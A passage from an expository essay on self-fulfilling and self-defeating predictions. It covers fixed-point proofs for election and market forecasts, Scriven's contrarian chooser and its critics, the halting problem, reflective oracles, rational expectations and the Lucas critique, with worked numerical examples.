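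For this reason, Palacio-Vera warns that forecasters may never find the figure that comes true, even though it exists. Past elections are only limited help, because each shows how people reacted to the one forecast they heard, and the candidates and voters have changed by the next election.

The proof does not give a way to find the forecast that comes true. A forecaster could try publishing each result as the next forecast. If the underdog election were held repeatedly, the forecasts would be 60%, 55%, 57.5%, 56.25% and so on, approaching 56.7%. But if voters reacted twice as strongly, so that R(p) = 0.60 − (p − 0.5) for forecasts in this range, publishing 60% would bring a result of 50%, and publishing 50% would bring 60%. The forecasts would alternate between the two forever and never reach 55%, the forecast that would come true.

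The philosopher Roger Buck overlooked this in 1963. Starting from Morgenstern's regress, in which every corrected forecast provokes a new reaction, he argued that a correct public prediction is possible if the corrections converge on some value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake and said that he had misunderstood their theorem. The 55% forecast, for example, would come true even though the corrections never reach it. Kloeckner (2020), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, proved that when voters choose their ballots in response to the previous round's result, such cycles can persist despite small changes in the voters' behaviour. Machine learning researchers now study when repeated correction does succeed.

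The proof also does not rule out several correct forecasts. If the bandwagon effect is steep enough in places, the line can cross the diagonal more than once, and the forecaster's choice among the correct figures then helps decide the election.

### Whole votes and continuous curves

In 1982 the philosophy journal *Inquiry* published two attacks on Simon's proof and his reply. One of the critics, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert, objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables. People cast whole votes, so a candidate's share changes in steps, and Brouwer's theorem does not apply to quantities that change in steps. The cosmologist John Barrow later made the same point in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf replied in a review that this "completely misses the point". In a 1998 letter to a newspaper, *In short*, Barrow repeated that the theorem cannot be applied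 to discrete things like choices.

Aubert and Barrow are right about small groups. Suppose three people are electing a chair. One always votes for Ann, one never does, and the third votes for her only if the published forecast gives her less than 50%. Ann then gets two of the three votes if the forecast is below 50% and one if it is 50% or more, so any published forecast is wrong.

In a large electorate, the steps are too small to matter. If a million voters follow the underdog formula as closely as whole votes allow, a forecast of 566,667 votes produces either that many votes or one fewer, and newspapers don't print forecasts that precise. The objection would matter again if many voters switched at the same published figure, like drivers who all have the same limit. How evenly voters' switching points are spread is an empirical question.

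Aubert also objected that mathematics alone cannot establish facts, not even facts about what is possible. Simon's result withstands this objection if it is read as a conditional: if the vote responds to the forecast without jumps, then some forecast will come true. Evidence is needed to show that the vote does respond this way. Aubert also thought the proof redundant, because experience already shows that published election forecasts sometimes succeed. But a forecast may have succeeded because few voters paid attention to it, and an example in which nobody reacted would not refute Morgenstern's claim that reactions make a forecast fail.

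*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), the other attack in the journal, argues that Simon's case depends on assumptions about how society works and that the mathematics contributes little to it. It also objects to treating people's responses to knowledge about themselves as an odd disturbance. Simon did assume that each published figure leads to one definite result, but voters might also care where the figure came from. A raw poll of 56.7% may win the other candidate some sympathy, but voters who learn that the pollster got 56.7% by subtracting their expected sympathy from 60% may be annoyed and react differently. The pollster would then need the reaction function for adjusted forecasts, and the proof would apply to that function if it had no jumps. Simon was still writing about the problem 43 years after his first paper, in *On the possibility of accurate public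 prediction* (1997).

### A market that keeps moving

In the 1954 model, the forecaster publishes one forecast and the market produces one price. The Austrian economist Kurt Rothschild asked in 1964 what happens over many seasons. He used the cobweb model of farm prices, in which growers plant according to past prices, so high prices lead to a glut, which then leads to a shortage. According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild found that if the market is stable to begin with, a correct published forecast lets the price settle after ever smaller swings. If the forecasts are incorrect, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether people believe them fully or partly.

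The wheat market can illustrate both results. In this example, half of the growers believe the forecast each year and the others expect last year's price. The table compares a correct forecast with one that is always 6 too high.

| Year | Price with no forecast | Price with a correct forecast | Price with a forecast 6 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 90 | 96 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 105 | 100.8 | 99.8 |
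| 3 | 97.5 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 101.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

The correct forecaster publishes 96 in the first year, because half of the growers still expect 120, and the swings then die out faster than they would without a forecast. The other forecaster keeps the price near 99 for good, because half of the growers go on expecting 105 and plant slightly too much every year. The damage is small, about 1 percent, but it lasts as long as growers trust a forecaster who is always wrong in the same direction.

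Palacio-Vera's own model addresses that last assumption by having people learn from their errors. Each period they move their expectation some fraction of the way towards what actually happened. In a crowd made up entirely of hermits, such as drivers avoiding traffic, each extra point in the expected share lowers the actual share by a point. Suppose an expectation of 60% would prove correct, but people expect 70%, so 50% turn up. If they correct their whole error, they expect 50% next time and 70% turn up, and the two figures keep alternating. If they correct 80% of it, their expectations go from 70% to 54% to 63.6%, getting closer to 60% each time.

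A forecaster who announces 60% as the long-run figure will eventually be right even if few people believe the announcement, because the crowd reaches 60% by itself. Unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster, this one does not need to know how far people will believe the forecast. As Palacio-Vera acknowledges, the method works only if the crowd settles before something else changes the 60%. It also does not help predict tomorrow's figure.

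Credibility matters most when everyone is a tracker, like the depositors in a bank run. The share of people who act is whatever share they expect, so any forecast comes true if everyone believes it, even if the forecaster has no private knowledge of the outcome. If people only partly believe the forecast, it fails, and there is no long-run figure towards which they would correct their expectations.

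### Forecasts that reveal what the forecaster knows

Forecasters usually base their forecasts on data, and publishing a forecast can reveal that data. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy of traders facing uncertainty, where a forecast is correct if it gives the true odds. Jordan found that unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

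A small example shows how data can cause the trouble. A forecaster knows whether the month has been wet or dry in the grain region, but buyers in the city do not. If buyers stay ignorant, the price is 90 after a wet month and 110 after a dry one. But a dry month means that cheap imports will follow, so buyers who know it has been dry wait, and the price falls to 100. Buyers who know it has been wet expect no imports and buy at once, which raises the price to 100.

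Suppose the forecaster publishes 90 after wet months and 110 after dry ones. Buyers soon learn to infer the weather from the forecast, and the price is 100 every time. If the forecaster publishes 100 every time, buyers learn nothing about the weather, and the price is 90 or 110. Buyers can infer the weather whenever the two forecasts differ, but not when they are the same, so no rule for turning the weather into a price forecast is correct. If wet and dry months are equally common, a forecaster who ignored the weather could still announce equal odds of 90 and 110 and be statistically right.

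The example depends on an exact coincidence. If informed buyers paid 101 after dry months and 100 after wet ones, the forecaster could publish those two figures and be right both times. But the example shows that continuity can fail even when nobody is stubborn or contrarian. Buyers can tell wet months from dry ones however close the two published figures are, but they lose that ability as soon as the figures are equal.

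## From 1960: Agents who act against the prediction

The 1954 proofs do not cover contrarians, whose reaction to a forecast jumps from one option to the other. From 1960, philosophers asked whether contrarians show that human behaviour is unpredictable even under determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. If determinism is true, it seems that someone who knew enough could predict any choice, including a contrarian's.

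Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, held that human choices remain "logically indeterminate" until people make them, even in a deterministic world. According to Rummens and Cuypers in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), he counted a prediction as true only if it would hold regardless of whether its subject heard or believed it. In the bridge example, 70% is correct only if the drivers do not hear it and 60% only if they do, so MacKay would count neither as true. Rummens and Cuypers find this standard implausible. Hearing a forecast is an event like any other, and later events can depend on it. Once the service has decided what to publish, a particular share of drivers will take the bridge, and a statement of that share is true.

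### Scriven's theorem

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, made a stronger claim, that in some situations nobody can even form a correct prediction. His predictor tries to infer from a body of data which of several options a chooser will take. The theorem has three conditions:

- The chooser is rational and picks whatever serves her aims best.
- She wants to falsify the prediction, and cares more about this than about the difference between her options.
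- She knows what data the predictor has, and can work out what they imply before she has to choose.

Suppose a driver values the bridge at 10 and the tunnel at 4. The second condition requires that surprising the predictor be worth more than 6 to her. Suppose it is worth 7. If he predicts the bridge, the bridge gives her 10 and the tunnel gives her 4 + 7 = 11, so she takes the tunnel. If he predicts the tunnel, the tunnel gives her 4 and the bridge gives her 10 + 7 = 17, so she takes the bridge. If surprise were worth only 5, she would take the bridge whatever he predicted, and the prediction "bridge" would be correct.

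The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the data correctly imply that she will take the bridge. The predictor is rational, so he predicts the bridge. She has the same data and works out his prediction. Because she wants above all to prove him wrong, she takes the tunnel, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning shows that the data can't correctly imply that she will take the tunnel. The data therefore imply either a false prediction or none, and if all the data are true, they imply none.

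The predictor never announces anything in the proof. In the earlier example, the traffic service could announce "bridge" to a contrarian and privately predict "tunnel". This fails against a driver who meets Scriven's conditions, because she knows that the service knows her habit, so she works out the private prediction and takes the bridge. Reversing the prediction again does not help, because she can follow any number of reversals and defy the last one. Scriven's summary was "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

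A predictor can still succeed if the chooser is wrong about what he knows. Suppose she thinks he has only her travel record, which suggests she will take the bridge, but he also knows that she has seen the record and is a contrarian. He can then correctly predict that she will take the tunnel. Scriven advised a predictor with such an advantage to save it for when a lot is at stake, since acting on the prediction reveals what he knows.

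The theorem also allows vague predictions. If the chooser has ten routes and an observer learns that the predictor expects route 3, the observer can predict that she will avoid route 3, but not which of the other nine she will take. If her only options are a bridge and a tunnel, and one predictor expects the bridge and another the tunnel, she must prove one of them right. In general, with n options, she can be sure of defeating at most n − 1 predictors.

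### Percentages and elections

A predictor who cannot say what a contrarian will do might instead forecast how often she will make each choice. Scriven thought she could falsify this forecast just as easily. If the predictor concludes that she will take the bridge r% of the time, she can take it (100 − r)% of the time.

This rule makes every forecast wrong except 50%. If the forecast is 70%, she takes the bridge 30% of the time, and if it is 10%, she takes it 90% of the time. If it is 50%, she takes it 50% of the time, as forecast. The rule has no jumps, so Simon's proof applies to it, and the fixed point is the solution of r = 100 − r.

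To falsify every percentage, she needs a rule with a jump, like that of the contrarian driver who takes the bridge only if the forecast is below 50%. But then anyone who knows the rule and has heard the forecast can say which way she will go. If she tosses a fair coin instead, nobody can do better than even odds on any one day, but a forecast of 50% is correct. She can defeat the forecast of her odds or hide her choice, but no single rule does both. In the 1944 solution, Holmes hides his choice and lets Moriarty know that he will go to Dover 40% of the time. (Forecasters who may also randomize, over many rounds, are a later subject.)

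Scriven had a better argument against Simon's application of his proof to elections. Voters who see a forecast above 50% expect the candidate to win, so many of them may react once the forecast passes that point. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote without a forecast, but 10% of all voters desert him if a forecast has him winning. He then gets 45% if the forecast is above 50% and 55% if it is not, so no published figure is right. If only 3% of voters desert him, a forecast of 52% comes true. Such a jump is plausible, since 50% is the one figure that matters to the result, but Scriven offered no data on how many voters behave like this.

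### Who finishes computing first

Some readers objected that if psychologists knew everything about a person, he would have to do what they predicted. Scriven replied with a test in which someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, Scriven has falsified every guess, and there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that none of them matched the psychologist's prediction.

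The test shows that a person can defy predictions she hears. The theorem also requires her to work out predictions she does not hear, and the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson questioned this part in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They call the chooser the avoider. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he had enough computing power to finish his prediction, and the avoider can be sure of defying him only if she had enough to finish duplicating it. But each has to take account of the other's calculation, so the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed, without saying so, that both can finish their calculations against each other. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise.

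The premise that both sides can finish their calculations may fail. It is true if, for example, each side needs 10 steps plus half as many steps as the other side takes, and both have 20 steps. But if each side has to run through the other's whole calculation and then take one more step, each needs more steps than the other, so they cannot both finish. If the predictor finishes, the avoider has no prediction to defy, and the predictor is right. If the predictor does not finish, he can only guess.

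Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept the premise, which they thought ordinary language hides. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough power to predict her, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough power to escape him. It does not follow that both could finish against each other, though the inference is easy to make.

Scriven could suppose that the avoider has no limit and waits until the predictor has finished. But then the predictor could have no limit either, and unless the premise is true after all, both would calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson did not accept this as possible even in principle. They still granted that every predictor would fail against some avoider. But Scriven wanted to show that there could be an avoider against whom every predictor would fail, and his proof does not establish this.

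### Predictors inside the world

Rummens and Cuypers avoid the race by fixing when the prediction is made and then revealing it to the chooser. The predictor has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set moment, and the chooser then reads the slip and does the opposite. A correct prediction P would have to satisfy P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 does, however fast the predictor computes. This answers Lewis and Richardson only for a different case from Scriven's. Scriven's chooser has to reproduce a secret prediction instead of reading it, and the argument leaves open whether she can finish.

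Rummens and Cuypers also argue that, contrary to Scriven, the data do imply the chooser's choice. Suppose that the predictor, finding no correct answer, writes 0 by default, and the chooser then does 1. An observer outside the universe who knew its initial state and laws could foresee both events. Even the predictor can foresee them, but it cannot write down the correct answer, because writing 1 would make her do 0. The outside observer's prediction is not an event in her world and has no effect on her. To defy it, she would have to do the opposite of what she does.

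The slip of paper is a public prediction with only two possible values, and the chooser is the contrarian of the bridge example. Rummens and Cuypers compare her with a fatalist, who always does what the slip says, so either prediction would be correct. They regard such solvable cases as exceptions, and therefore give little weight to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1968 suggestion that a deterministic world might contain a "book of life", a full and correct account of one person's life that the person could read without making it false.

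A book of life is a self-consistent forecast with many entries, and such forecasts need not be rare. Of the four ways to respond to a yes-or-no forecast, only doing the opposite leaves no correct forecast. With N possible books, reading each one leads to one of the N lives they describe. If all reaction functions from books to lives were equally likely, the chance that no book came true would be (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 25% for two books and about 37% for very many. Real people do not react at random, and a reader who always defies the entry about breakfast makes every book wrong. Still, this calculation gives no reason to think that a correct book of life would require a strange coincidence. Finding the correct book among the N would be much harder, as it is for Simon's pollster.

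### Boxes, dominoes and pencils

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, replaces the human chooser with a box that has a red and a green light. When someone feeds it the prediction "green", it flashes red, and when someone feeds it "red", it flashes green. Such a box is easy to build and fully deterministic, so she asks what would happen if it were paired with a predictor who knew everything about the past.

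Her first answer is that nobody inside the universe could know enough. To be certain what the box will do one second from now, a predictor would have to know about everything that could reach it by then, including light now almost 300,000 kilometres away. The predictor cannot yet have received any signal about that light. It also cannot establish that the facts it has collected are all the facts there are.

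This limits every predictor, but it does not explain why the box in particular is so hard to predict. Anyone who sees which prediction goes into the box can say which light will flash, without knowing about distant light. Dorst (2022), in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a related point about measurement error. A device can work reliably with a lever anywhere within a certain range, so a predictor with imprecise data could still predict it.

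Ismael's other answer, which explains more, is that the prediction is itself one of the causes of the flash, and the box reverses its effect. The difficulty disappears if the predictor keeps the prediction hidden. A prediction's effect can also make it correct. If someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays is correct.

*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) shows the same effect with a row of five dominoes. Toppling the first one knocks over the rest, unless a heavy block props up the last. A player has to predict whether the last domino will fall by placing the block in one of two slots. The slot that props up the domino means "it will fall", and the other means "it will stand". Both predictions fail, even though the player knows everything about the dominoes. This is not mysterious, because the task is impossible. The player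 has to either prop up the domino and have it fall, or leave it without support and have it stand.

In another of Syrakos's examples, a student holds a pencil a metre above the ground and has to predict when it will land. The student gives the prediction by holding the pencil for the predicted number of seconds before letting go. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so every prediction is 0.45 seconds too early. The student is like the sellers who always charge one dollar more than the published price. Syrakos concludes that the puzzle has no bearing on determinism or free will, and for revealed predictions he is right. The word "human" in Scriven's title is also unnecessary, since Scriven himself noted that it is simple to program a computer to be a contrarian.

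### Machines that predict each other

Computer science has a similar example in the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a tester existed, someone could write a second program that runs the tester on a copy of itself and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about this program, so a tester that is always right cannot exist.

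Dorst notes that the argument has the same structure as the puzzle of the red and green lights. According to Dorst, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that this similarity helps to solve the puzzle. Syrakos objects that the halting problem is about an unlimited future, while the box has to flash at a definite time. Anyone can find out what a program does in a million steps by running it that long.

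Syrakos is right about the difference, but a contrarian program can also defeat a predictor with a deadline. Suppose a tester always takes at most a million steps to predict what a program will output. A program that can run for ten million steps can run the tester on itself and then output the opposite. A slower tester could predict this program by running it to the end, but another program could defeat that tester. So every predictor with a limit fails against some avoider, as Lewis and Richardson granted.

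In 1987, the economist Ken Binmore considered machines that predict each other and concluded that even a machine able to run any other cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to explain the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose the players are programs and each has the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever chooses.

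The economists Roger Koppl and Barkley Rosser used the Holmes–Moriarty problem to argue that forecasting has three limits. First, a standard theorem about computability implies that there are logical limits to forecasting the future. Second, a forecaster who keeps revising his beliefs on new evidence may never approach the truth if there are infinitely many possibilities. Third, no computer can perfectly forecast an economy whose members know the computer's forecasting program. Scriven's chooser is one such member, since she can run the program and then do something other than what it predicts.

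The last limit depends on what people do with the program. If their reactions change continuously with its forecast, as in Grunberg and Modigliani's market, at least one forecast is correct even if everyone knows how the computer produced it. Koppl and Rosser showed that no program works for every economy, but not how many economies contain people who would defeat a given program.

### Reflective oracles

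Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for programs to predict each other without running each other. The programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that gives answers they could not compute themselves. An oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs cannot in general predict programs that consult it, but a reflective oracle can. A program submits the code of another program and a probability p. The oracle answers "yes" if the other program's chance of outputting 1 is above p and "no" if it is below. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

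That exception is enough to handle a contrarian program, which queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering "no" would be wrong because it would always output 1. If the oracle answered "yes" 30% of the time, the program would output 1 70% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered "yes". Only an oracle that answers "yes" exactly half of the time is consistent, because the program's chance of outputting 1 is then exactly 50%.

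An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a weighted coin whose chance of heads is half of (value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1), here 37.5%. It asks the oracle whether this chance is above 50%, gets the answer "no", and takes action 0. The method still works if the payoffs depend on other agents who consult the same oracle, because no agent has to simulate another.

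Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half of the time. If Holmes and Moriarty had such an oracle, they would follow the 1944 odds. Neither could use it to learn the other's actual choice, because the oracle randomizes afresh for every question.

Holmes and Moriarty would no longer need a reason to keep to particular odds when they are indifferent between their options, because the oracle breaks the tie for them. But a game with several equilibria has a reflective oracle for each, and the agents agree on one equilibrium only because they share an oracle.

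No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are "limit computable", according to Kusum (2026) in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. This means a program can produce a series of approximations that converge on the oracle's answers, though there is no general way to tell how close any of them is.

Kusum uses such an oracle to improve Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every hypothesis a program can express and gives the shorter ones more weight. Those programs cannot compute the method's own forecasts, so its hypotheses may not include a data source that reacts to them. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses include everything a program can compute from the forecasts, and Kusum proves a limit on how much better any of them can predict than the method itself. Scriven's rule is one of these hypotheses. If the data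 come from a contrarian who takes the bridge (100 − r)% of the time when the forecast is r%, the limit implies that the forecasts will approach 50%, the only accurate forecast.

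## 1961–1976: Rational expectations and the Lucas critique

In the 1954 proofs, a forecaster outside the market looks for a figure that will come true once people hear it. The American economist John Muth proposed in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961) that people in a market usually expect that figure already, and he called such expectations "rational". He had just written a book on production planning with Modigliani and Simon, two of the three economists behind the 1954 proofs.

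### A farm market

Suppose farmers plant a crop a year before they sell it, and nobody can store it. At price p, buyers want 120 − 2p units per farmer, and each farmer grows as many units as the price he expects. The price is therefore 60 minus half of the expected price. If a forecaster publishes 50 and the farmers believe it, they grow 50 units each and the price is 35. Only a forecast of 40 comes true, because 60 − 40/2 = 40.

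Farmers in the cobweb model expect last year's price. Whenever they expect a price above 40, they get one below it, and they never notice the pattern. Muth objected that if an economist's theory predicted prices much better than the farmers did, the economist could profit from it by farming, speculating in storable goods or selling forecasts.

Suppose that growing x units costs a farmer x²/2. When the price is 35, a farmer who expected 50 and grew 50 units earns 35 × 50 − 1,250 = 500. A farmer who expected 35 grows 35 units and earns 612.5, so a correct forecast is worth 112.5. If half of the farmers buy a correct forecast and the others still expect 50, the price is 38 and the forecast is worth 72. Once all the farmers expect 40, the price is 40 and the forecast is worth nothing.

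This argument depends on good forecasts being cheap. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) points out that whether competition drives out poor forecasters depends on the cost and technical difficulty of forecasting well. In the farm market, a farmer who expects a price of 45 when it will be 40 loses only 12.5 out of a possible profit of 800, so he would not pay much for advice.

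### What Muth claimed

Muth hypothesized that the expectations of firms with the same information are spread around the prediction of the correct economic theory. One farmer may expect 37 and another 43, but their errors cancel out as long as most farmers do not err in the same direction. Muth did not claim that farmers solve equations or predict perfectly. When Simon and others complained that economists assumed too much rationality, Muth replied that economists' models of change over time "do not assume enough rationality". Hayek had treated correct foresight as part of the definition of equilibrium, whereas Muth made a claim about real firms' expectations that evidence could contradict.

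Muth also concluded that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect unless the forecaster had inside information. Farmers who already expect a price of 40 learn nothing when someone announces 40. If someone announces 50, farmers who understand the market know that 50 cannot come true, so they go on expecting 40 and the price is still 40. In the 1954 proofs, the forecaster had to know how people would react to a forecast. Under Muth's hypothesis, the farmers work out the price themselves, so the private prediction is also the correct public one.

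A forecaster with inside information can still change the price. Suppose a plant disease will cut every farmer's harvest by 12 units from now on, and only the forecaster knows. If the farmers expect a price of 40, they harvest 28 units and the price is 46. If the forecaster publishes 44 and they believe it, they harvest 32 units and the price is 44, as forecast.

If nobody warns the farmers, they see a price of 46 and must decide what to expect next year. If a single season of bad weather raised the price, they should still expect 40. If a permanent disease raised it, they should expect 44, which corrects their forecast by two-thirds of its error. Muth showed that when all shocks are permanent, the best forecast corrects the last one by a fixed fraction of its error, and that the fraction depends on how strongly buyers and farmers respond to price. Economists had already fitted such formulas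 to farm data. On Muth's account, a formula that fits well stops working when the type of shock changes.

Muth's evidence for rational expectations was modest. In the cobweb model, firms' expectations should move in the opposite direction to actual prices, but in surveys they moved in the same direction as the outcomes, by less. Rational expectations would produce this pattern, because the actual price is the expected price plus a surprise, so it varies more. Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler had also found in the 1930s that cycles in pig prices were too long for the cobweb model. These findings count against the cobweb model more than they support Muth's, since any cautious forecaster who is right more often than not would also understate changes.

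### Inflation and unemployment

Economists largely ignored Muth's paper at first, according to the Boston University lecture slides *Rational Expectations*, but it later became central to macroeconomics. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas used Muth's idea to criticise the large statistical models with which economists compared government policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he accepted that these models made good short-term forecasts but argued that they could not show what a new policy would do. Their equations describe how people behaved when they based their plans on forecasts of what the old policy would bring. A new policy changes people's forecasts and therefore their behaviour, so the old equations no longer hold.

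His best-known example is the Phillips curve, a relation in which unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. In Lucas's explanation, a seller who sees the price of his own product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. When inflation is higher than sellers expected, they mistake part of it for higher demand for their own products and produce more.

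Suppose unemployment is 6% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. For years, people have expected 2% inflation, while actual inflation has varied between 0 and 4%. The government then announces that it will aim for 6% inflation, and people believe it.

| Inflation | Unemployment when people expect 2% | Unemployment when people expect 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 9% |
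| 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 8% | 3% | 5% |

In the old data, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government that relies on this pattern raises inflation from 2% to 6% and expects unemployment to fall from 6% to 4%, but unemployment stays at 6%.

If the government raises inflation without announcing it, the old relation holds for a while. Suppose people close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year. Unemployment is then 4% in the first year, 5% in the second and 5.5% in the third. Lucas noted that the statistical models had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his time but not the worse trade-off that followed.

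Adding past inflation to the equation does not solve the problem. Suppose inflation tends to persist, so people expect 1% plus half of last year's figure. The statistician will find that unemployment equals 6.5%, minus half of this year's inflation, plus a quarter of last year's. This equation gives 6% unemployment when inflation stays at 2% and 5% when it stays at 6%, so higher lasting inflation still seems to reduce unemployment by a percentage point. But people who know that inflation will stay at 6% expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 6%. Economists had run simulations of this kind to test whether permanent inflation leaves unemployment unchanged, and Lucas argued that these tests were beside the point.

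Inflation surprises also have less effect on output when inflation is erratic. In Lucas's model, if surprises in the general price level have the same variance as individual product prices around that level, sellers attribute half of an unexpected price rise to their own product. If the variance of the general surprises triples, they attribute a quarter to it, and the same surprise raises output by half as much.

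### Consumers and tax credits

One of Lucas's two other examples concerns how much people spend when their income changes. He used Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share of their long-run income, which they estimate from past incomes, giving recent years more weight. Suppose they give 40% of the weight to the current year, with the weights shrinking by 40% for each year further back, and spend 90% of their long-run income. The government then promises everyone a permanent extra $1,000 a year. People who believe the promise immediately raise their yearly spending by $900. With Lucas's formula and a 5% yearly discount on future income, an economist who applies the old weights forecasts an increase of only $387 in the first year, $592 in the second and $715 in the third. The error shrinks toward zero over time, but it would never disappear if the payment grew every year.

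The other example is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. But in a slump, governments make these credits temporary so that firms will buy machines now instead of later.

At the rates Lucas used, 14% for interest and 15% for wear, a firm pays $29 to use a $100 machine for a year. A permanent 10% investment tax credit lowers the price of machines in every year and cuts this cost by $2.90. If the credit lasts only this year, the firm pays $90 plus $12.60 in interest, and next year the remaining 85% of the machine is worth $85. The year's use then costs $17.60, which is $11.40 less than without the credit.

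The firm also has a reason to wait in years without a credit. A one-in-five chance that the credit will return next year and lower the machine's value adds $1.70 to the expected cost of buying now. Starting the credit therefore lowers the cost by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent credit does. Lucas considered this case realistic. He found a ratio of about seven for credits that come often but never last. He assumed firms adjust fully within a year and thought the true ratios were probably somewhat smaller. Even so, the Hall–Jorgenson estimates could be several times too low.

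### Lucas's remedy

Lucas recommended that economists model the decision behind the behaviour: what people want, what limits them and how they forecast. For example, Friedman's theory that people spend a share of their long-run income still holds after the government promises them $1,000 a year. The promise changes only their estimate of that income, which an economist can recalculate.

To predict how people will respond to a policy, an economist has to know what they expect the government to do. Lucas therefore compared policy rules, such as a tax credit that comes and goes with known probabilities, instead of single surprise measures. He argued that economists can predict how people will respond only when they and the public have the same understanding of the policy, so a government that wants to forecast the response must tell citizens what its policy is. He did not claim that people see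 through a new policy immediately or that fixed rules always work better than an official's judgement.

Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's strategy is open to his own critique. A government that has changed its rule once may do so again. If people allow for this, they behave differently under the new rule than they would if they thought it permanent, just as firms respond differently to a temporary tax credit than to a permanent one. Grossman proposes that economists also model how governments choose their policies.

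Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. Lucas thought it only occasionally important for short-term forecasts. Keynesian economists, who had built many of the models he criticised, doubted that it explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. In 1996, Stanley Fischer observed that practising economists routinely mention the critique and then claim either that it does not apply to their work or that they have dealt with it. Judging by the invented numbers above, both sides can be right. An old equation remains useful for a year or so if people adjust slowly to an unannounced policy, but it can fail at once if the government announces a large change.

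### Learning the forecast

Muth and Lucas describe people who already have the right expectations. Farmers who do not know the market's equations might form the right expectations by averaging all the prices they have seen. Averaging is the simplest form of least-squares learning, because the average is the number with the smallest total squared distance from past prices.

Suppose the farmers respond three times as strongly to price as before, so that the price is 60 minus 1.5 times the expected price. The self-consistent forecast is now 24, but the farmers start by expecting 30.

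| Year | Price if farmers expect last year's price | Price if farmers expect the average of past prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 23.4 |

The price swings further from 24 each year if farmers look only at last year's price, but it approaches 24 if they average past prices, because a high price and a low price partly cancel out.

Let b be the change in the price when everyone's expectation rises by one, here −1.5. If everyone expects the last price to recur, expectations converge to the self-consistent forecast only if b is between −1 and 1. If everyone instead expects the average of all past prices, the error in the expectation after n prices is the previous error multiplied by 1 − (1 − b)/n, so it shrinks to zero whenever b is below 1. If b is above 1, each new price is further from the self-consistent forecast than the expectation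 that produced it, so the average moves away from that forecast.

Learning by averaging past prices can also be too slow to be useful. If b is 20/21, for example, about four-fifths of the original error remains after 50 prices, while expecting the last price to repeat leaves about 9%. If b is −20/21, averaging reduces the error to about 2% of its original size after two prices. People who do not know which kind of market they are in cannot tell in advance which method will work better.

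### Learning to forecast in the laboratory

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues in Amsterdam tested markets with these two values of b in 2003 and reported the results in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004). They divided 78 participants, mostly students, into 13 groups of six. Each participant forecast the next price in each of 50 rounds and earned up to half a euro per round for accuracy. Participants could see past prices and their own forecasts but not other participants' forecasts, and they had only a general description of the market.

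In six of the groups, high forecasts lowered the price, as in the farm market. The price was 20/21 × (123 − the average forecast). In the other seven, high forecasts raised the price, as when investors buy shares they expect to go up. The price was 20/21 × (the average forecast + 3). The computer added a small random amount to each price. The self-consistent forecast was 60 in both kinds of market.

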